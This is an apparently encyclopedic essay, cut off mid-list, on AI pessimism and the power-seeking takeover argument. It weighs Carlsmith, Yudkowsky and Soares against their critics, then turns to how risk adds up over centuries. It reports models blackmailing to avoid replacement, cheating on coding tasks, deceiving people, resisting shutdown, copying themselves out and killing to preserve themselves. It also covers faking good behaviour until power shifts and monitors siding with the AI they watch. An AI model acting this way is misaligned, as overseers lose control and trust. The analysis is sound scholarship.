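# Long-run pessimism about humanity and advanced AI, and the moral responsibility of the researchers who build it

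## What the pessimists claim, and where the view comes from

Long-run pessimism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that humanity will probably fare badly if people build AI more capable than themselves. Philosophers and campaigners hold this view, and so do some of the researchers who build AI. This raises a question of moral responsibility, since a person who thinks a technology might kill everyone and helps to make it anyway seems to owe everyone else an explanation. The fear is older than computers. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that people dismissed him. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

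### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people can. A single AGI system could, for example, keep a company's books, argue a planning appeal and design a chemistry experiment, each to a professional's standard. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A government negotiating against a superintelligence would be about as outmatched as a club player facing a chess engine.

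Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to cut the number of customer complaints, and the agent hides the complaints form. The firm has an alignment problem, even though the number of complaints has gone down.

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of what their future could have held. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be one, and so would a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction. People might live comfortably off automated industry and even hold elections, yet have no way to change how the industry runs. Whether such a world also counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much better one thinks the future could have been.

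### Three separate claims

Pessimists argue that catastrophe is likely if someone builds superintelligence, and they predict that someone will build it despite the warnings. They also judge that the result would be bad, and that machines taking humanity's place would be a real loss.

Some people accept one of these claims and reject another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds the conditional about as firmly as anyone. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the institute also campaigns for an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, which would make little sense if it thought such AI was inevitable. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, took nearly the opposite position. He expected and welcomed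 intelligent machines, but rejected "the idea that machines will dominate humans simply because they are smarter" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, can accept both the conditional and the forecast and still deny that anything would have gone wrong.

The probability of catastrophe from superintelligence is the probability that someone builds it, P(B), multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if someone does, P(C|B). Suppose Ana puts P(C|B) at 80 per cent but thinks governments have a 75 per cent chance of preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Her total is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. Ben is certain that someone will build it and puts P(C|B) at 20 per cent, so his total is 1 × 0.2, also 20 per cent. Ana and Ben reach the same total but disagree about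 both probabilities and about what to do. Ana has reason to work for a ban, while Ben, who thinks a ban is hopeless, has reason to work on making the system safer.

### Fatalism, present harms and the weaker view

Few prominent pessimists hold the fatalist belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that the danger might be ten years away or less. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports him adding that all countries share an interest in keeping AI from replacing people and will end up cooperating to prevent it. He questioned whether they would do so in time, which assumes that acting in time would help. The forecast that someone will build superintelligence regardless comes closest to fatalism, but a person who accepts it can still care how carefully the builders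 work.

The view that the risk is too high to ignore, whatever its exact size, is often called pessimism, but it is a much weaker claim. Hinton's public argument is of this kind. He had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that this figure had no scientific basis. Hinton replied, as 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. This comparison does not depend on catastrophe being probable. On Hinton's figures humanity more likely survives than not, so they do not by themselves make him a long-run pessimist. Huang's objection is also weaker than it seems, because Hinton had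 already conceded to the BBC that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate. Given that concession, it is harder to see how he could dismiss a figure of 1 per cent as silly in the same interview.

The best-known collective warning is similarly modest. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton signed, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed when the release went out. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent could sign it in good conscience. This helps explain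 why so many signed, and it limits what one can infer from their signatures. Some later warnings are more specific about timing. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), though that falls short of calling the loss likely.

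Worry about the present harms of AI is also distinct from long-run pessimism. AI can contribute to fake images, fraud and job losses without being superintelligent, and a person can campaign against these harms while thinking talk of extinction absurd. People can also hold both concerns. The press release called it "crucial" to address harms that people already feel, and in his first interviews after leaving Google in 2023, Hinton talked as much about fabricated pictures and text as about machines taking control.

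### From Wiener to Hinton

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he cited checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the people who had programmed them. He also argued that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, and that an off switch is no use to people who do not know they need it. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

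In 1960 Wiener gave a rule that writers on alignment still quote. When people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He worried that a machine trained on war games would win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. He also thought that people want such machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders wanted their slaves to be, and that the two aims conflict: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His evidence was a checkers program and some fables about wishes, and he offered no odds or dates. His argument was about the structure of the problem and does not depend on the technology of his time.

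Wiener saw scientists as part of the problem. In an earlier passage on cybernetics, included in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described the moral position of the field's contributors as "not very comfortable". They were handing their work to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima", and he did not think they could suppress the work. By 1960 he was urging scientists to use their full imagination to examine where their new powers might lead.

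The British mathematician I. J. Good explained how machines might come to surpass people. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already thought that machines designing better machines could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single machine "oracle", under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict. His 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" contains the version usually cited, which organism.earth reproduces in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

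Good did not offer this as a reason to stop. The paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers usually cut this condition, as Gizmodo points out. The condition is odd, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had any control over it.

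Bill Joy, an engineer and chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide public. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had persuaded him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, expected computing power to reach human level by about 2030 and grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology as technologies whose products, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. He also took seriously a passage in Kurzweil's book describing how people could lose control gradually, without any rebellion by machines. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society is too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the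 Unabomber. When he showed such material to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy could not share that calm. He now suspected that he was making tools for "the technology that may replace our species", which made him "very uncomfortable".

Hugo de Garis, who led a group building "artificial brains" at Utah State University, expected advanced AI to lead first to a war among humans. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) predicted that machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people, which he called artilects, would become possible later this century. Humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects even at the risk of extinction, and Terrans, who would rather exterminate the Cosmists than run that risk. The resulting war would kill billions.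 The evidence for this forecast of "gigadeath" is weak. A later conference paper, also by de Garis and also called *The Artilect War*, shows the graph behind it, which extrapolates from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the artilect war. The trend is based on only three data points, and no war since 1945 has come near the line. He also reported that his lecture audiences split about evenly on whether to build artilects, but people who choose to attend such lectures are not a representative sample of humanity.

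"Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," de Garis wrote, and he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" never to build artilects. But he was horrified that history might condemn him as the "father of gigadeath", and he wrote the book so that the public could stop people like him in time. He saw no need to stop yet, because he thought near-human AI was decades away and useful robots would come first. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, where commercial and military momentum makes the rise of such machines look "unstoppable" without a mass political movement. If he was right about momentum, every year of postponement would make stopping harder. Around 2008 he was still building artificial brains, as director of a four-year project in China.

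Hinton's change of mind had more effect than any of these writings because it came from the centre of the field. For years he had thought neural networks inferior to the brain. He had expected it to take decades for machines to surpass people: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said in an interview quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. By May 2023, impressed by five years of progress, he had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, and he left Google to talk freely about the dangers. He had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought the United States should not stop while China and others continued. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a more recent version of his worry, close to Wiener's, that an AI pursuing the goal people gave it "may derive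 subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

### The builders in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their American rivals include Meta and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some months behind. OpenAI says it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, Anthropic says it wants the world to make the transition to transformative AI safely, and Meta has promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, said in 2023 that the technology would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before" (Prakash 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). These companies are aiming for, or expect, the advanced AI that the pessimists' conditional supposes.

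### Risk and blame

AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that Geoffrey Hinton used to answer questions about dangerous research by quoting Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, on the pull of anything "technically sweet". By 2023 Hinton partly regretted his work, and the article quotes him consoling himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

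That excuse closely resembles the pessimists' forecast that someone will build superintelligence anyway, but the forecast is about how much danger humanity is in, while the excuse is about whether Hinton did wrong. He could still be at fault even if someone else would have done the same work. A researcher who helps to build a system that she believes has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone may wrong other people even if the system turns out harmless, much as a driver who speeds through a red light is at fault even when the other cars brake in time. Conversely, if great danger built up through "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances", as Joy thought it could, and ended in catastrophe, it might be impossible to find the person whose step was the wrong one.

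## The argument that advanced AI would take control from humanity

Ana and Ben disagreed about P(C|B), the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. Ana's estimate of 80 per cent needs a supporting argument. Wiener described machines that pursue the wrong purpose and Good described machines that improve themselves, but a machine could do both and still let people switch it off. The takeover argument gives a reason why it might not. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided that argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability, so that a critic can say exactly which step fails.

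### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. They also understand the world well enough to work out how having more power over people would affect those plans. Such a system, here called an advanced agent, need not be a superintelligence, since it could excel at hacking and strategy but be mediocre at physics.

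The premises are that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build advanced agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build advanced agents that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some agents that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
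5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% |
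| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The damage grows into disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in the same proportion, so doubling the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe agents gives 10.3 per cent. Someone who thinks that governments would nearly always contain a trillion-dollar accident might cut the figure for disempowerment from 40 to 10 per cent, which would give 1.3 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his totals ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

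The method may also bias the result downwards. Few people like to write down 99 per cent, so each extra premise tends to shrink the product. A person who is 90 per cent sure of each of six premises ends up at 53 per cent. It is also hard to imagine properly that the first four premises have come true when estimating the fifth. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He thought this check showed little, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. The total is also a floor for the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an advanced agent out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so.

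By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate for 2070 to more than 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the probability that advanced AI destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. This figure has no end date, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. He also wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem, and working through it in detail made him more pessimistic.

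### Whether people can and will build advanced agents

*The Problem* (2024), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, gives physical reasons to expect that AI will not stall at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can often enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the birth canal limited the size of human brains. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most tasks that bring power.

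Language models work on a much wider range of tasks. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) notes that AI systems struggled with basic reasoning two years earlier, but by September 2025 were drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematics problems and diagnosing illnesses at expert level. This rapid progress gives little sign of a limit, though it does not show where it will end. It is weaker evidence about strategy or persuasion, where answers are harder to check than mathematical proofs.

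AI can also speed up AI research, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. Whether this causes an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that capability I grows at the rate dI/dt = I^p, starting from 1. If p = 1, growth is exponential, and capability is finite at every date. If p = 2, then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If p is below 1, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses "singularity" only for the case where capability becomes infinite in finite time. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, but in this model a small change in the returns to research can turn steady progress into an explosion.

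In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the returns are probably too low for an intelligence explosion, because good ideas get harder to find, physical limits get closer, and the slowest step in a process holds up the rest. His examples include computer chips, where keeping up the old pace of improvement takes many times more researchers than in the early 1970s. The natural reply is that AI could supply the researchers, since a company that has trained one capable system can run many copies of it.

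*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* lists writing code, using hardware more efficiently and selecting training data among the parts of AI development that AI can help automate. But extra researchers would not remove every bottleneck, because experiments also take computing power and time. Thorstad's objection weakens forecasts of a sudden takeover more than it weakens Carlsmith's argument, which depends on AI becoming very capable but not on this happening suddenly.

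Carlsmith left a 20 per cent chance that the incentives to build AI that plans would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most tasks without it. That looks less likely now that the leading companies sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Developers also disagree about the danger, and the ones who think it small are the most likely to go ahead, so someone could build a machine that kills its owner even though nobody has an incentive to do so knowingly. A ban would also be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, which have little commercial use and take large facilities to make.

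### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to see what is right and do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it never discovers that it ought to win or to relieve poverty instead.

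The usual objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. In practice, high intelligence might still tend to come with decent goals, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Human children, for example, learn moral reasoning along with other kinds of reasoning. But a machine, like some people, could write an excellent essay on ethics without being moved by its conclusions. The thesis therefore removes one reason for comfort without giving any reason to expect bad goals. To give such a reason, pessimists need to explain how training goes wrong.

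They describe two ways that training could produce a system with the wrong goal. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when the agent in the earlier example hid the complaints form. Or they may reward the right thing and still get a system with a different goal that happened to produce the same behavior during training. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an advanced agent that would never seek power in any circumstances. But he assigned a probability of only 40 per cent to the premise about safe agents, because developers need only a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many failures. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but only if it cared about what happened after deployment, expected to gain from waiting, and escaped detection.

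### Why power would be useful

An advanced agent with the wrong objective might try to stop people from correcting it, because correction would prevent it from achieving that objective. A leaking nuclear reactor does great harm, but it does not resist the people cleaning it up. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems can both use more computers, and neither can finish its work after someone has switched it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that, whatever the goal, "humans are a liability" to an agent that wants to be sure of reaching it, because they can intervene.

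Several researchers have tried to prove something of this kind, most prominently Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a toy version of the idea, an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, being switched off. The right door leads to three more doors, each with a different outcome. If one assigns four different values to the four outcomes at random, the best outcome has a 75 per cent chance of being behind the right door, and an agent that picks the best outcome will then go right. With 99 outcomes on the right, the chance is 99 per cent. Most goals therefore lead the agent to keep its options open, even though it doesn't value options for their own sake.

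Critics reply that this falls well short of a takeover, because developers do not assign goals at random and refusing to be switched off is much less than overthrowing governments. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that neither the usual informal defence nor the theorems establish it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds the theorems limited, because they assume specific things about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. But it defends an "important kernel of truth" in the thesis, and shows that power is a convergent goal, to differing degrees, under several definitions of power.

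*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow by deriving the incentive to escape human control without assuming any distribution of goals, but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict that an agent will try to escape. That concession seems right, and it matters for the premise about damage. Most people would also find more power useful, but few try to seize a country, because they would probably fail, have other things to do, and care about the people they would have to hurt. An agent that was confident of success and did not care about the people it would hurt would lack most of these restraints. Whether future agents will be like that depends on their training, so a theorem about random goals cannot settle the question.

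### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger case

Carlsmith's figures imply that humanity is more likely to survive than not. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They do not say when this will happen. They base their argument on how companies make AI.

Engineers build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, over trillions of words, until the outputs improve, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can read the resulting numbers to find out what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not crafted". Training for success at difficult tasks also produces goals, in the modest sense in which a chess engine tries to win by defending its pieces, setting traps and taking whatever openings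 it finds.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect these goals to match the ones the developers intended. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but left them with a love of ice cream. A taste for sugar and fat served reproduction well enough until supermarkets made both easy to get. Similarly, an AI's drives might produce helpful behavior in training and something quite different once it has more options. A superintelligence could then remake the world to suit those drives, and people would die because it had other uses for what they need to live. If they resisted, they would be as outmatched as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

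Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject nearly all of this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that the comparison with evolution fails because evolution can change only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. The genome contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, so evolution has only loose control over what the animal comes to want. They think training is more like human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the question, but that does not settle whether the objection is right. Although it considerably weakens the evolutionary analogy, the objection does not show that direct adjustment gives an AI the goals its developers intend, because they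 can adjust only for the behavior they measure.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory makes no predictions that anyone could test before superintelligence arrives. Under the theory, bad behavior by a chatbot confirms that it has alien drives, while good behavior is only role-playing. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The complaint is partly fair, but the two cases differ because companies select models for seeming friendly, while nobody picked the colleague out of millions of variants for seeming generous. A model's friendliness is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than the colleague's generosity is.

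### Whether models pick up human values from human text

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them pursue it. Language models, in contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before developers shape their behavior. A model can understand a concept without caring about it, but training can at least build on the concept. Carlsmith also accuses some pessimists of using evidence selectively, by treating bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard but not treating good behavior there as a sign that it is easy.

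Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behavior by real models as evidence of alien drives. Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, made antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognizably human vices. This is a good reply to the claim that AI is alien, but it does little to rebut the claim that AI is dangerous. An AI that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced is acting as the convergence thesis predicts, and it harms its victim whether or not its motive is human.

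Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the wider hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They write that acting nicely 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way, and most of them would not lead it to leave people a share of the future. Carlsmith grants that current models may well have strange motives, and that a system which optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values would produce a world that people would find worthless. But he denies that anyone needs to build such a system. Developers can instead aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, which leaves more room for error. An image classifier can see cats in a somewhat inhuman way and still sort photographs reliably. Similarly, a model could have odd reasons for refusing to deceive its operators,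 as long as it refuses whenever it has the chance to deceive them.

The argument then depends on whether good behavior carries over to situations unlike those in training. Carlsmith finds the record fairly encouraging, because quite simple training methods have produced models that behave well in many, though not all, situations that are at least somewhat new to them. Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to how strangely models behave when users give them inputs designed to break their safeguards, and take this as a guide to how a smarter AI would act in a new environment. Both kinds of evidence are limited, since ordinary use seldom gives a model a real chance to seize power, and a future AI may rarely encounter inputs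 designed to make it misbehave.

### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI could kill everyone, when engineers can learn from their mistakes, and a time after, when nobody would survive a serious mistake. They argue that whatever method the engineers use must work on the first try after the change, because nobody can safely rehearse that situation. They compare testing the method on weaker systems to preparing a spacecraft for Mars with tests conducted only on Earth.

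Barnett and colleagues see no reason for such a sharp division, because there is a long range of cases between a helpless AI and one that could conquer the world. They note that Microsoft is already in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range and people to correct faults along the way, as they did with cars, planes and earlier language models. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise finds that the book never explains why the division should be so sharp.

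However, gradual progress helps only if developers can see the AI's faults. An agent with long-term goals has reason to behave well while it is weak, and Carlsmith notes that it might keep doing so long after deployment, until the balance of power shifted. So an AI could pass a thousand tests and still fail when failure was dangerous. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith proposes getting the AI to follow instructions where failure is harmless and preventing it from faking good behavior there. If both efforts succeed, getting it to follow instructions in dangerous situations becomes much easier, though he thinks the methods for preventing faking could easily fail.

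A visible disaster might also give people time to act. Carlsmith expected a good number of these warnings, which is one reason he put the premise about trillion-dollar damage no higher than 65 per cent. Kraus makes a similar point about a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects a rogue AI even after a horrific plague. Such inattention is hard to believe, although people who notice a danger do not always respond well to it.

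### Whether a misaligned AI would win

Even a hostile superintelligence would need to turn its intelligence into control. Carlsmith put the probability that trillion-dollar damage would lead to full disempowerment at only 40 per cent. He equated $1 trillion with the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a great deal of damage but far less than it would take to end human government. Kraus lists obstacles that an AI like Sable would face if people took ordinary precautions: tighter security around its code, safeguards at biological laboratories, and other AI systems that monitor its messages. Inventing new weapons might also require slow physical experiments, however fast the AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the monitoring systems could side with the AI they are supposed to watch. That might happen, but it assumes that alignment has failed in all these systems.

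Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the broadest version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that AI will also spread only as fast as institutions can adapt, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They think people can control an AI without necessarily getting its goals right. Operators can limit what a system has access to, audit it and keep the means to stop it, as they do with other hazardous technology. In their view, intelligence becomes dangerous only when people give it power, which they can decline to do.

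In a follow-up later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or harmless. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within the decade. Their remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether such AI is coming soon.

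Their case for control is persuasive for careful operators, such as hospitals and nuclear plants, but less so for a company whose rival gives its agents more freedom and gets more work out of them. Carlsmith wrote that, because of this pressure, safety methods must be competitive as well as effective, or cautious developers will fall behind. An AI would not need to break into every institution if enough of them had already given it access.

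Carlsmith was most confident in his last premise, that permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe, though he admitted that he had not thought about it very much. He gave it a probability of 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent includes the possibility that the machines would make something good of the future, as successionists hope.

### What the evidence has changed

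Events have strengthened the premises about feasibility and incentives more than any others. Treating both as certain and leaving Carlsmith's other original figures unchanged nearly doubles his first total, to 9.9 per cent.

Evidence of misbehavior has also accumulated, but it is harder to interpret. Carlsmith reports that by November 2025 models had shown they would deceive people, resist shutdown and copy themselves out of their developers' control. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Such behavior shows that a model can work against human oversight without anyone intending it. But the models mostly acted for reasons that a person can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of one going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. Sloan's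 *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. Since OpenAI has strong reasons to say otherwise, his statement is good evidence that the problem is unsolved, but it is little guide to whether anyone can solve it in time.

The difficulty of building safe agents, the chance that unsafe ones do great damage and the chance that the damage becomes permanent all remain matters of judgement. Two people could accept all the evidence so far, treat the first two premises as certain, agree with Carlsmith's 95 per cent for the last, and still reach very different results. One trusts testing and ordinary security, and gives the three disputed premises 20, 40 and 10 per cent, for an overall probability of about 0.8 per cent. The other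 expects deception and thinks a superintelligence would be very hard to stop, so he gives them 80, 90 and 80 per cent, for an overall probability of about 55 per cent.

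## Whether small risks add up to near-certain loss over the centuries

Carlsmith's first estimate covered the years to 2070. But people who survive the first superintelligence may build a second, and the systems of the next century may be even more dangerous. A risk that humanity would probably survive once can be almost impossible to survive many times. So someone can be fairly optimistic about the next fifty years and still be pessimistic about the long run.

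### How risks accumulate

Let r be the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given period, assuming that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving many periods is the product of (1 − r) over all of them. If the risk is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years is below 1 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every period, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81 per cent.

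If every risk is below 1, humanity has a positive chance of surviving for ever only if the sum of the risks, S, is finite. For any risk r, 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the chance of survival is at most e^(−S), which falls to zero if S grows without limit. The chance is also at least 1 − S. If S is finite, the risks after some date add up to less than 1, which leaves a positive chance of surviving all of them. In the halving example S is 0.2, so the chance is between 80 and 82 per cent.

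Catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period, 5 per cent (a half of that) in the second, about 3.3 per cent (a third of the original) in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. But that may take a very long time, as the chance of survival is still about 47 per cent after 1,000 periods and 24 per cent after a million. For most purposes, humanity's chance of lasting a particular length of time matters more than whether catastrophe is certain eventually.

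Thorstad (2023) warns in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk. If the risk per period is a constant r, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, a constant risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. Many of the writers Thorstad criticises put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

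### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, consider the danger from AI over a few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a world where AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. Where Carlsmith listed what would have to go wrong, they list four ways in which things could go right:

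- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Ban:** humanity forbids the research that would make it so (they call this a "cultural plateau").
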